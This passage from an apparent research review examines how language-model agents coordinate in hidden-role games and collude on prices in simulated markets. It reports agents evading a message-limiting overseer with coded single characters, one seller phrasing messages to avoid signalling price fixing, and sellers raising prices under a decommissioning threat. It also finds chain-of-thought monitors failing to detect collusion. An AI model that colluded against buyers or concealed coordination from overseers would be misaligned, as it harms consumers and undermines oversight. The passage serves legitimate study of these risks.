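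Versions of the game differ in how much the hidden players can say to one another at night. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between AI agents, uses a six-player game called Secret Mafia, in which the two mafia players have a private channel. In the Werewolf game in *Even More Deception* (2026), the wolves can't communicate at all, and one wolf picks the victim alone to prevent disagreement.

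Avalon leaves even more to tacit coordination. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studies GPT-5.1 agents playing a five-player version in which two players are evil and learn each other's names at the start. Each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone debates the proposal and votes on it, and the chosen players secretly play "success" or "fail". The mission fails if anyone plays "fail". The good side needs three successes in five missions, but even then the evil players can win by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who they are. The evil players confer in private only once, just before that guess.

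Suppose both evil players join a three-player mission. If both play "fail" and the group sees the number of fail cards, everyone learns that two of the three are evil. If each leaves the sabotage to the other, the mission succeeds. They have to decide who will sabotage the mission without communicating privately.

### How large a mafia makes a fair game

Theory gives a sense of how often a hidden team should win without any skill in deception. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed a game with R players, M of them mafia. The group votes out one player each day, and the mafia kills one citizen each night. In the simplest version, nobody has special powers.

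The citizens' best strategy is to vote together to eliminate a randomly chosen player. To choose that player, everyone announces a random number at the same moment, and the sum determines who is eliminated. The mafia can't steer the result as long as at least one citizen picks at random, and the citizens can enforce it while they are a majority. No other scheme does better, because mafia members can follow it too and pass for citizens.

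The mafia's best reply to this strategy during the day is to vote for the same player as everyone else. A hidden team that votes this way can't be identified from its votes until it has a majority and no longer needs to hide.

Under these strategies, the group exiles a mafia member with probability M/R each day. A day and a night together remove two players, so the expected value of M(M − 1)/R after one round is

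(M/R) × (M − 1)(M − 2)/(R − 2) + ((R − M)/R) × M(M − 1)/(R − 2) = M(M − 1)/R.

The quantity stays the same on average, so its starting value is a good guide to how the game will end. The mafia usually dies out if the value starts near zero and usually reaches a majority if it starts large. The two sides have comparable chances when M is on the order of √R. In simulations, Braverman and colleagues found even odds when M was about 0.643√R, or 64 mafia members among 10,000 players.

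If the game includes a single detective, who learns one player's side each night, the mafia instead needs a fixed share of the population to stand a chance. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues use to prove this, the detective collects the names of citizens, secretly sends them the list and asks the group to vote the detective out. The exile reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can then act as a secret team, voting together to beat the mafia.

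The same arithmetic works for the small games that language models play. In a game with six players, two of them mafia, that starts with a night, five players remain on the first day. A random exile removes a mafia member two times in five. If it removes a citizen instead, the mafia equals the citizens in number and wins. After a correct exile and another night, three players are left, and a random exile finds the last mafia member one time in three. The citizens therefore win 2/5 × 1/3, or 13%, of games and the mafia wins 87%. With nine players and three wolves, the citizens win 3/8 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 3%.

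These figures leave out seers, doctors and witches, who should help the majority. Even so, a hidden team that wins most of its games in a small group may have done no more than kill at night and vote as most other players did.

### What private talk is worth

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, developed a general theory for games of this type. Their hidden-role equilibrium is the best joint strategy for the majority against a hidden minority that knows the strategy and responds as well as it can. The majority has to commit to its strategy first. If the minority committed first, the majority could agree on a password that the minority didn't know and identify the minority's members in the first round.

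In one example, every player picks 0 or 1 at the same time, and one player is secretly an adversary. The others win only if all the picks match, including the adversary's. With five players and no communication, they win one time in 16. Talking in public doesn't help, because the adversary listens, works out which number the others favor and picks the opposite.

With private channels, their chance rises to one in six. The honest players can use cryptographic methods to imitate a trusted go-between who tells each player privately what to pick. The go-between draws at random from the 12 patterns in which at most one player differs from the rest. An adversary told to pick 0 then faces six equally likely possibilities:

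- The other four were all told 0.
- The other four were all told 1.
- One of the other four is the odd one out, which can happen in four ways.

The adversary wins automatically in the last four cases, but whichever number it picks, it loses in one of the first two.

Here private talk helps the honest players, who need to keep their plans from an infiltrator. Hidden players who already know one another may gain less from it. Carminati and colleagues showed that in Avalon with five or six players, the evil side would do no better if one player controlled all its members. When the majority plays optimally, the evil players all have the same information, so they have nothing to tell each other. But optimal play is very unlike ordinary conversation, and a hidden team might still benefit from planning against opponents who merely talk.

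They also calculated exactly how often the good side wins when both sides play optimally. With five players, it wins 30% of games without special roles and 67% with Merlin. With six, the figures are 33% and 75%. The calculation allows players to exchange private messages.

### Win rates with language models

| Game | Players | Games | Hidden team won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, agents remember earlier games (Ellawela) | 5 to 10 | 60 | 67% |
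| Avalon, no memory | 5 to 10 | 60 | 80% |
| Werewolf, no help tracking roles (Gao and colleagues) | 9 | 200 | 80% |
| Werewolf, help for everyone | 9 | 200 | 61% |
| Werewolf, help for the good side only | 9 | 150 | 75% |
| Werewolf, help for the wolves only | 9 | 150 | 69% |

Ellawela ran 188 games of Avalon, and these 120 allow a comparison of agents with and without memory. The agents with memory wrote notes on one another after each game, once everyone's role was public. In a separate run of 50 games with the same five agents, those with the best reputations later joined 46% more missions than those with the worst. Memory might help the majority spot hidden players by their habits, but chance could explain the gap between 67% and 80%.

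In the five-player games, which are the closest match to the theory, the good side won 8 of 20 (40%), whereas optimal play would be expected to win 67%. A side with a true win rate of 67% would win eight or fewer games out of 20 only about 1.3% of the time. The good side had no private channels, which may account for part of the shortfall. Optimal play would secure the 67% even against the best possible evil team, so evil's extra wins can be explained without assuming brilliant teamwork.

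Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed to build trust and then sabotaged later ones, which looked like patient deception. They did this in nine of 12 five-player games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort in the main runs and none of six in a small matched set. But one evil player can do this alone, and Ellawela doesn't report whether the partners divided the work, for instance by having only one of them play "fail" when both were on a mission.

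*MINDGAMES* covers many more games, 6,214 of Secret Mafia, including 882 in the final stage. Its rankings are hard to interpret because half of the final-stage games contained at least one invalid move. The top-ranked agent among the smaller models made errors in four of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them, and in 61 an opponent's error ended the game. Games ended by an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game takes eight to 12. An agent could therefore rise in the rankings largely by avoiding the errors that other players made.

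One team in the competition raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. If players were exiled at random in a game without special roles, villagers would win 13% of games and the mafia 87%. The agent's high win rate as mafia is therefore weak evidence of skill, and its initial win rate as a villager suggests that it was learning little from the discussion.

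Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 Werewolf games with a single DeepSeek model. In some games, a separate program estimated how likely each player was to hold each role and gave the agents its estimates. The good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39% with these estimates. Without them, the wolves won partly because of their opponents' mistakes. The witch used her poison in 29 of the 200 games without estimates, and in 22 of those she poisoned a player on her own side. With estimates, she used it in 11 games and poisoned her own side in four.

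Surprisingly, giving the help only to the wolves lowered their win rate more than giving it only to their opponents did. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. The program can't have taught the wolves who their allies were, because they already knew. Nothing in the data supports the idea that the wolves stopped working together, though someone who saw only their win rate drop from 80% to 69% might have concluded that.

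### Voting together, defending and sacrificing

How allies treat one another would be better evidence. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) measured how often the wolves all voted for the same player during the day. The game includes a jester, whom the wolves should avoid voting for.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
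| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 75% | 83% | 100% |

*Triadic Werewolf* attributes the rise to the public debate, which lets the wolves settle on a target. But everyone's votes tend to converge after a debate. In the first round with DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, 82% of all votes went to the most popular target. Two players who each independently voted for the top target that often would agree at least 67% of the time (0.82 × 0.82). The DeepSeek wolves agreed less often than that. The GPT-4.1 wolves agreed more often, but they cast 60% of their first-round votes for the jester, which looks more like the jester fooled each of them than like they had a plan.

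By the third round, the wolves agreed every time with both models, while the same calculation gives only 50% to 61%. This is better evidence of coordination, although some of the increase may be automatic, because a lone surviving wolf can't disagree with anyone and there are fewer players left to vote for.

Gao and colleagues describe voting against a teammate as a strategic move, but they didn't count such votes. The indirect evidence comes from their wolves-only games, where agents acted against their top suspect in 9% of decisions. That suspect was usually a teammate, because wolves know who their teammates are, but in 10% of decisions it wasn't a wolf. The 9% could fall entirely within that 10%, in which case the wolves never acted against each other.

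When a wolf defends its ally, it may be following a suggestion in its prompt. The prompts in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025), for example, suggest defending a teammate who is being criticised. A defence that follows such a prompt is evidence that the agent can protect an ally, but not that it tends to do so without the suggestion.

In Secret Mafia, some mafia agents also exposed their teammates by accident, because their private reasoning ended up in their public messages. Several teams fixed this with software that published only the part of the output meant for the other players. *MINDGAMES* does not report how often these leaks happened. They are a direct failure of concealment, but a team can still win after one.

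It would be useful to compare how often pairs of wolves and pairs of villagers in the same game vote together or defend each other. If the wolves do so more often, their alliance is probably part of the reason. An experimenter could also run the game without telling the wolves who their allies are, to see what difference that knowledge makes.

### Why winning isn't enough

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, show how much a hidden player's success depends on everyone else. Their game, Mini-Mafia, comes down to one mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who has to decide which of them to believe. Over 14,000 games, they modelled the mafioso's chance p of winning as

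log(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how well the villager responds to the difference.

If m − d is −1, the mafioso is somewhat outmatched. With the same skill throughout, it wins 50% of games against a villager with v = 0, who is effectively guessing, 27% when v = 1 and 12% when v = 2. In the experiments, Grok 3 Mini made the right choice as the villager 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, so the same mafioso would appear far more skilled against Claude.

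Mini-Mafia can't measure coordination because it has only one mafioso. If it had two, their teamwork would be another unknown affecting the win rate. A badly coordinated pair could win as often against gullible villagers as a well-coordinated pair could against sharp ones.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in The Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based. They had one model fill every seat on a team and gave it a separate chess-style rating for each side. GPT-5-mini scored 1076 as the hidden spies, and Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, scored 1050. On the side that has to find the spies, they scored 1296 and 603 respectively. A model could be very bad at working out who was on which side and still do fairly well on the hidden team.

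Language models have also been poor at the majority's task when judging games they had not played. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to infer every player's role from records of Avalon games. Using only public information, a language model scored 14% for accuracy, compared with 27% for random guessing. A program that ruled out impossible combinations of roles and weighed the players' claims scored 34%. Stronger models than those of 2025 may reason better, in which case hidden teams could lose more often even if they coordinate just as well.

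### The rules name the allies

The hidden players in these games rarely have to find one another. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), Werewolf agents rated from 1 to 10 how sure they were of each player's identity. Wolves gave every teammate a 10, because under the rules they know who their teammates are, while their ratings for villagers ranged from 3 to 9.

A model that knows its allies may still lose track of them. Xu and colleagues also asked for every player's role from the viewpoint of a mafia member, who can deduce all the roles from the rules. The language model's best guess was right for only 77% to 82% of players.

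In Ellawela's Avalon games with seven or ten players, one evil player, called Oberon, doesn't know its teammates, and they don't know it. Its prompt told it to sabotage missions and try to work out who its teammates were. This setup would test whether agents can recognize hidden teammates, and 40 of the 188 games included it, but Ellawela reports only who won, not whether Oberon identified its team.

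The majority faces this problem in every game, since each villager has to work out which other players are on its side. Carminati and colleagues give an example where solving it can take very little. Three players, two of them loyal, have to elect one of themselves. If the outsider also claims to be loyal, the loyal players can do no better than choose at random, which elects a loyal player two times in three.

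Now suppose that one loyal player's card has a small extra mark. Both loyal players say truthfully whether their card has the mark. The outsider has to give one of the same two answers or expose itself, so its answer matches one loyal player's. The player whose answer nobody else gave must be loyal, and the group can elect that player every time. The mark has no other use in the game, and the exchange is public. Copies of one model may share something comparable from training, but none of these experiments looked for it.

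## Auctions and pricing games: sellers who coordinate against buyers

Sellers in a market start out as rivals, unlike players in Werewolf, whom the rules assign to teams. But sellers would all earn more, at the buyers' expense, if they kept their prices high. Firms that agree to do this form a cartel, which is hard to hold together because each member can take customers from the others by charging slightly less than the agreed price. AI agents that set prices therefore have to work out, by talking to their competitors or watching their prices, whether those competitors will cooperate.

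### A double auction

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models play five buyers and five sellers in a market for heavy metals. Each lot of metal was worth $100 to a buyer and cost a seller $80. In each of 30 rounds, every buyer could post a bid and every seller could post an asking price. The software then paired the highest bids with the lowest asks. If the bid in a pair was at least as high as the ask, the two agents traded one lot at the average of the two prices.

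For example, a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 lead to a trade at $93, from which the seller gains $13 and the buyer $7. Every trade creates $20 of value, and the price only determines how the two sides split it. Agrawal and colleagues take the even split, $90, as the competitive price. This choice is partly a convention, because with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade. An average above $90 therefore shows that the sellers got more than half of the value, but not that they colluded.

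In most sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest using the messages to fix prices. The sessions in the table below used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so the results are out of date as a measure of what models can do.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
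| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 | $450 | 28 |

(The last column divides the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot, so it is only a rough guide. If everyone traded in every round, the sellers would sell 150 lots.)

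Messages seem to have encouraged the sellers to coordinate. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's private reasoning, but not the messages, and rated how much the seller was trying to coordinate. Its ratings were higher when sellers could talk. Sellers who could talk also kept their asks above $90 on average, and their asks grew more alike over the session. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain. The average price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the intervals for the two conditions overlap, and Agrawal and colleagues ran only ten sessions of each kind.

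The talking sellers also earned less, $451 in total against $613, because they sold roughly half as many lots. On the same rough estimate, the buyers' total gain fell from nearly $1,000 to about $400. The sellers coordinated, but this wouldn't count as collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' payoff definition, which requires the members of a colluding group to gain from it. The drop in the sellers' profit is uncertain, since the profit intervals overlap as well ($381 to $521 with messages and $385 to $919 without). Talking sellers turned more of their high asks into profit towards the end of a session, so they might have done better in a longer market.

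### An overseer and a demanding boss

In some sessions, an overseer agent read the sellers' messages each round and scored them from 1 to 4 for collusion. The sellers' prompt included a warning that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. Once the overseer gave a 4, the software limited every seller's messages to five characters for the rest of the session.

Under an overseer, the average price fell to $86.24, clearly below the $90.52 that sellers got when they could talk unobserved. But sellers who never had messages averaged $87.71, and the intervals for these sellers and the overseen ones overlap. Losing the message channel could therefore account for most of the drop, whether or not the sellers cared about being watched. It would help to know how prices change when an overseer only watches.

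Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after the limit took effect. They sent single characters such as "~" and "↓", which Agrawal and colleagues read as suggestions to hold or lower prices, and one seller that planned to remind the others to be patient sent "wait". Asks became more scattered under the overseer, so these signals probably didn't achieve much. Another GPT-4.1 seller planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". This looks like an attempt to conceal collusion, although a seller that wanted to obey the rules might have written the same thing.

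Pressure from a chief executive had a much larger effect. The added message told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission a seller that failed to maintain healthy profit margins. Prices rose to about $96 and stayed there even with an overseer. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put satisfying the boss ahead of avoiding punishment.

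The high price may have a cause other than collusion. A seller whose survival depends on its average price has reason to refuse low-priced trades whatever its competitors do, because a trade that never happens can't lower the average. Agrawal and colleagues also mention this possibility. Still, the sellers did coordinate openly in their messages. Ten rounds into one session, when nobody had sold anything, a seller kept its ask at $96.77 and told the others that "seller unity" was their strongest tool. One could test how much such messages mattered by putting the same pressure on sellers who can't communicate.

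### How the threat of a price war can keep prices high

Sellers who can't talk to each other may still keep prices high if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows how this works with figures for four sellers whose similar products cost $1 each to make.

- If all four charge $2.05, the price that maximises their combined profit, each earns $0.20 per round. Economists call this the monopoly price, because a single owner of all four firms would choose it.
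- If one seller drops to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05, it earns $0.34 and the others earn $0.08 each.
- If all four compete, the price settles at $1.33 and each earns $0.08.

In a single round, undercutting pays. But suppose that the market goes on indefinitely, and that every seller charges $2.05 until somebody undercuts and $1.33 forever after that. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next round, so that a patient seller has a δ close to 1. Then

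- keeping the price high is worth 0.20 + 0.20δ + 0.20δ² + … = 0.20/(1 − δ), and
- undercutting is worth 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.95, keeping the price high is worth $4.00 and undercutting is worth $1.86. With δ = 0, the seller cares only about the current round and undercuts. The two options are equally good when

δ = (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive this condition for two sellers and extend it to cases where a price cut may go unnoticed. If the other sellers detect an undercut with probability ρ, the figures above give a threshold of 0.14/(0.14 + 0.12ρ). The threat of retaliation is weaker when price cuts are harder to detect, so a seller needs a δ of at least 0.70 when its rivals notice half of all cuts, and at least 0.92 when they notice one in ten.

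Sufficiently patient sellers could sustain many prices between $1.33 and $2.05, so they still have to settle on one without discussing it.

Software could coordinate on high prices before language models were used to set them. Lee recounts that Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs learned by trial and error to charge high prices, punish price cuts and then return to the high price. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents also reached high prices without communicating, and often expressed concern about price wars in their written plans.

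### Two sellers who never talk

Keppo and colleagues tested the theory with two sellers, each run by a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Each product costs $1 to make, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. The sellers aren't told how demand depends on price. Each round, the prompt shows each seller up to 100 past rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, usually along with the other seller's prices. It also gives a value of δ, either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted).

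| Sellers | Average price | Compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | +22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | +10% |
| Two patient, only one sees the other's prices | $1.58 | +7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | +21% |

Each row averages ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. As the theory predicts, patient sellers kept prices high, and the price increase shrank to 7% when one seller couldn't see what the other charged.

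In one run, the seller without price data settled on $1.60 and stayed there. Its better-informed competitor tried $1.65 early on, got no response, and later found that it could charge $1.55 and take some of the other's customers. The seller at $1.60 never retaliated because it couldn't see that its competitor had undercut it.

The patient sellers also mentioned price wars repeatedly in their written reasoning. This is suggestive, but models' stated reasons don't always match what drives their choices. A more direct test would force one seller to cut its price and measure how the other responds.

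Keppo and colleagues describe collusion among AI agents as fragile, but their tests with GPT-5-mini, another 2025 model, make this less clear. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price, and with unequal data they still charged $2.09, or 42% above it. Both prices are higher than the monopoly price. By the demand formula, two sellers charging $2.31 would each earn about $0.24 per round, hardly more than the $0.22 they would earn by competing. At $2.09 they would each earn about $0.32. Unequal data therefore lowered the price but probably raised the sellers' profits, because it brought the price closer to the monopoly level, where their combined profit would be highest.

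With four or five sellers, prices stayed further above the competitive level than Keppo and colleagues report. Three patient DeepSeek sellers averaged $2.00 and four averaged $1.63, while five never settled on a price and ended at around $1.51. Keppo and colleagues put these prices at 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price, and conclude that having more sellers breaks up collusion. But they compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee uses the same demand settings and finds a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers, which means the four DeepSeek sellers charged about 23% more than the competitive price, much the same as two sellers did. For five sellers, the same formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31, and they charged about 15% more than that.

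### Do copies of one model collude more?

If every firm buys its pricing agent from the same AI company, the agents may predict one another more easily, which suggests that a market with several different models would be more competitive. Keppo and colleagues found some support for this when they paired a patient DeepSeek seller with one of the older trial-and-error programs. The program's price kept changing, the pair never settled, and prices ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The researchers suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm.

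However, pairing two sizes of the same language model had almost no effect on the final price. The sellers took longer to settle, 458 rounds on average instead of 195, but still charged 21% more than the competitive price. In one run, the larger model held a fairly steady price while the smaller one experimented before beginning to follow it.

In September 2026, Lee tested models from four companies in the four-seller market described above. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash were each the cheapest model their company offered, and Lee turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. The sellers couldn't communicate, but they saw everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds and kept short notes for themselves. Lee ran every combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

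The collusion index in the table is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. It can fall below 0 if prices are too low or so high that customers leave.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
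| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and single-model markets averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in the market mattered more than how many there were. Gemini and Claude together came closer to the monopoly profit than either did in a single-model market, while the market with one of each model was nearly competitive. These individual comparisons are tentative because none of the mixing effects passes Lee's main statistical test after correction for the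 number of comparisons. The effect in the market with one of each model does pass a secondary test.

GPT-5 nano had the clearest effect. Markets that included it settled in 11 of 100 runs, compared with 102 of 120 for those without it. It kept moving its price a little towards the others' prices, and they kept responding. The trial-and-error program in Keppo and colleagues' experiment disrupted coordination in a similar way. In both cases, having one participant that kept adjusting seems to have mattered more than differences among the sellers. A regulator that encouraged variety might therefore get a more competitive market or one like the market with Gemini and Claude, depending on which models firms chose.

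The GPT markets also show that high prices alone don't establish collusion. Four GPT sellers charged $2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price, which hurt buyers and left the sellers with less profit than they would have earned by competing. Words such as "cooperate" and "coordinate" appeared in 0.5% of their notes, compared with 53% of Gemini's and 46% of Claude's.

Agents' own statements about collusion aren't reliable evidence either. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price and half settled between $1.60 and $2.20, but sellers in both groups described the outcome as tacit collusion.

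### Matching prices without recognising one another

Gemini sellers opened at exactly $3.00 every time, and Claude sellers at exactly $2.50. Four copies of Gemini therefore charged the same price in the first round without communicating. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers also settled at $3.00, although this is so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half what it would have made by competing. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative arrangement.

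The copies opened at matching prices because they had the same habit. Agrawal, Keppo and Lee didn't tell sellers which models their competitors ran on, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would treat a copy of itself as an ally.

Copies of one model had no advantage in Decrypto, and market experiments don't show one either. Lee summarises a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of firms chose how much to produce. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash colluded about as much with one another as with copies of themselves. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers earned $638, compared with $603 for GPT-4.1 alone and $536 for Claude alone, but the intervals overlap widely. These sessions also used a mix of buyers. GPT-4.1 sellers had earned only $451 in earlier sessions with different buyers, so the change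 of buyers coincided with almost as large a change in profit as letting sellers exchange messages did.

Lee's data also raise doubts about whether retaliation kept prices high. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices about half the time after a competitor newly undercut them, but in later rounds they did so only about a fifth of the time. A threat can work without being carried out, but here competitors did undercut, and usually no price cut followed. Prices may have stayed high largely because the sellers had stopped adjusting them.

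When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the DeepSeek sellers made more profit by charging slightly less. Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. Gemini's index was 0.59 and DeepSeek's was 0.87, far above the 0.24 that DeepSeek sellers reached among themselves. Gemini's high opening price had pulled the market up, so an investigator who looked for the firm that benefited most would find a follower rather than the seller that first set the high price.

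### Telling sellers that they are being watched

The overseer in the double auction both watched the sellers and took away their messages. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a test of just telling sellers that they are being watched. Two copies of a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 set prices in the same kind of two-seller market that Keppo and colleagues used. Some prompts added that the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts or both to make sure it wasn't colluding, but didn't mention any penalty.

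| Added to the prompt | Average price | Collusion index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Behaviour monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Thoughts monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Both monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |

The announcement may have had some effect when it mentioned behaviour, but the intervals overlap. Prices stayed above the competitive price of $1.47 in every case.

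In another version, the prompt hinted that working with the competitor would be profitable. Sellers given this prompt colluded more when they were told that their thoughts were being monitored, with a collusion index of 0.62 compared with 0.32 for unmonitored sellers. The intervals don't overlap, but this was one of nine comparisons between monitored and unmonitored sellers, and the other eight showed no similar increase. The result would need to be replicated before anyone concluded that monitoring can increase collusion.

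The researchers also added a warden, another copy of the model, that could fine the sellers. With two sellers, the warden made little difference, lowering the index from 0.44 to 0.39. The test is weak evidence about real penalties because the researchers told the warden to fine as little as possible and barely affect profits. The fines came to about 4% of what the sellers earned.

Telling a seller not to collude can work much better, at least with a more capable model. GPT-5.4 sellers charged $1.55 when told only to maximise profit, and $1.47, the competitive price, when also told to avoid collusion. Given the same instruction, the small DeepSeek model raised its price to $1.90 and earned less, apparently because it was confused. GPT-5-mini went too far the other way in Keppo and colleagues' tests, charging about $1.04, just above cost. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues,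 however, a ban written into the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

These results don't show how GPT-5.4 or newer models would respond to an announcement that someone is watching, because the researchers tested that only on small DeepSeek models. Such an announcement also differs from an instruction not to collude, which changes the seller's task. A seller that only knows it is being watched still has the task of maximising profit, and it could go back to high prices once it believed that nobody was watching.

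Reading the sellers' chain of thought may reveal little about how collusive they are. The researchers steered the sellers' internal activity, as Karabag and colleagues did in Chameleon, to make them more or less collusive. The index ranged from almost 0 to 0.78, but a judge model that read the sellers' reasoning always put the probability of collusion between 32% and 34%. Six other judges tracked the change no better. Llama 3.3 70B rated the reasoning of the most competitive sellers 7.6 out of 10 for collusion and that of the most collusive sellers only 3.2.

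Steering produces collusion artificially, and it may have broken a link between reasoning and behaviour that would otherwise exist. When the prompt openly told sellers to collude, the 7-billion-parameter judge did detect it, and its average rating rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The sellers' reasoning may therefore be more useful for catching a firm that orders its agent to collude than for catching an agent that starts colluding without being told to.

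Competition law usually requires evidence of an agreement, and it largely tolerates tacit collusion, partly because people find it hard to sustain. The researchers argue that AI agents remove that difficulty while leaving no evidence of intent in either the firm's prompt or the agent's reasoning. They therefore propose certification, in which firms would show in test markets that a pricing agent behaves competitively before using it. They acknowledge that an agent might recognise the test and behave differently afterwards.

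One objection is that simulated markets are too simple to predict what would happen in real ones, where costs differ and competitors come and go. The researchers reply that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable demand. The experiments above partly support the objection, since small changes in data, model or prompt changed prices substantially. This sensitivity is also a reason to test the exact agent and prompt a firm plans to use.

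### Can numbers alone serve as signals?

Sellers who can't send each other messages can only signal through their prices. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether numbers alone can influence another agent, using two-player games instead of markets. Both players in a game ran on the same model (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3). Before choosing whether to cooperate, each player had to send exactly ten numbers, which had no agreed meaning and came with no explanation.

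The players mostly repeated numbers from the rules. In the game Snowdrift, two travellers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each prefers the other to clear it. Each gets 3 points if they share the work, and a player who leaves it to the other gets 5. Buscemi and colleagues gave one GPT-4o player a cooperative personality and the other a selfish one. In 18 of 50 games, the cooperative player sent ten 3s and then cooperated, while the selfish player replied with ten 5s and did not cooperate. Each seemed to be naming the outcome it was playing for.

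Researchers tested whether messages affected the receiver by checking whether the most common number in a message predicted the receiver's choice. In single-round games, it did in 21 of the 60 testable combinations of model, game, personalities and number format, compared with about three expected by chance. When a computer program replaced the players' messages with random numbers, none of 53 combinations showed a significant link.

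However, the link was just as common, appearing in 23 of 57 combinations, when the players were told only to produce random numbers, with no mention of communicating. The models' numbers weren't very random, and the patterns in them were related to what the other player did next. So the link doesn't depend on a player intending to send a signal. It may not always depend on a player reading one either. The first player's numbers could influence both the reply it received and its own later choice, so the reply and the choice would be linked even if the player ignored the reply.

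The numbers also weren't a reliable code. In Stag Hunt, a game where cooperation has the best outcome but is risky, the cooperative GPT-4o player sent 4s and received 3s in 18 games, then cooperated in half of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging numbers reduced cooperation from 49% to 34% for GPT-4o pairs with different personalities. Selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5, however, cooperated 53% of the time after exchanging numbers and only 2% after exchanging messages in English.

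Prices are harder to use as signals than these messages. An agent gives up nothing by sending ten 3s, but a seller that raises its price to invite others to follow loses customers until they do. The others also have to see the higher price, which is why the attempt to charge $1.65 in Keppo and colleagues' market with unequal data got no response.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that monitors look for patterns in the numbers agents exchange, because these patterns appeared in all four models while the effects on behaviour did not. In the single-round games, the five most common numbers made up 65% to 100% of what each model sent when it used decimals. This check would be harder to apply to prices, which repeat for ordinary reasons in any stable market.

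## Colosseum: a private channel inside a cooperating team

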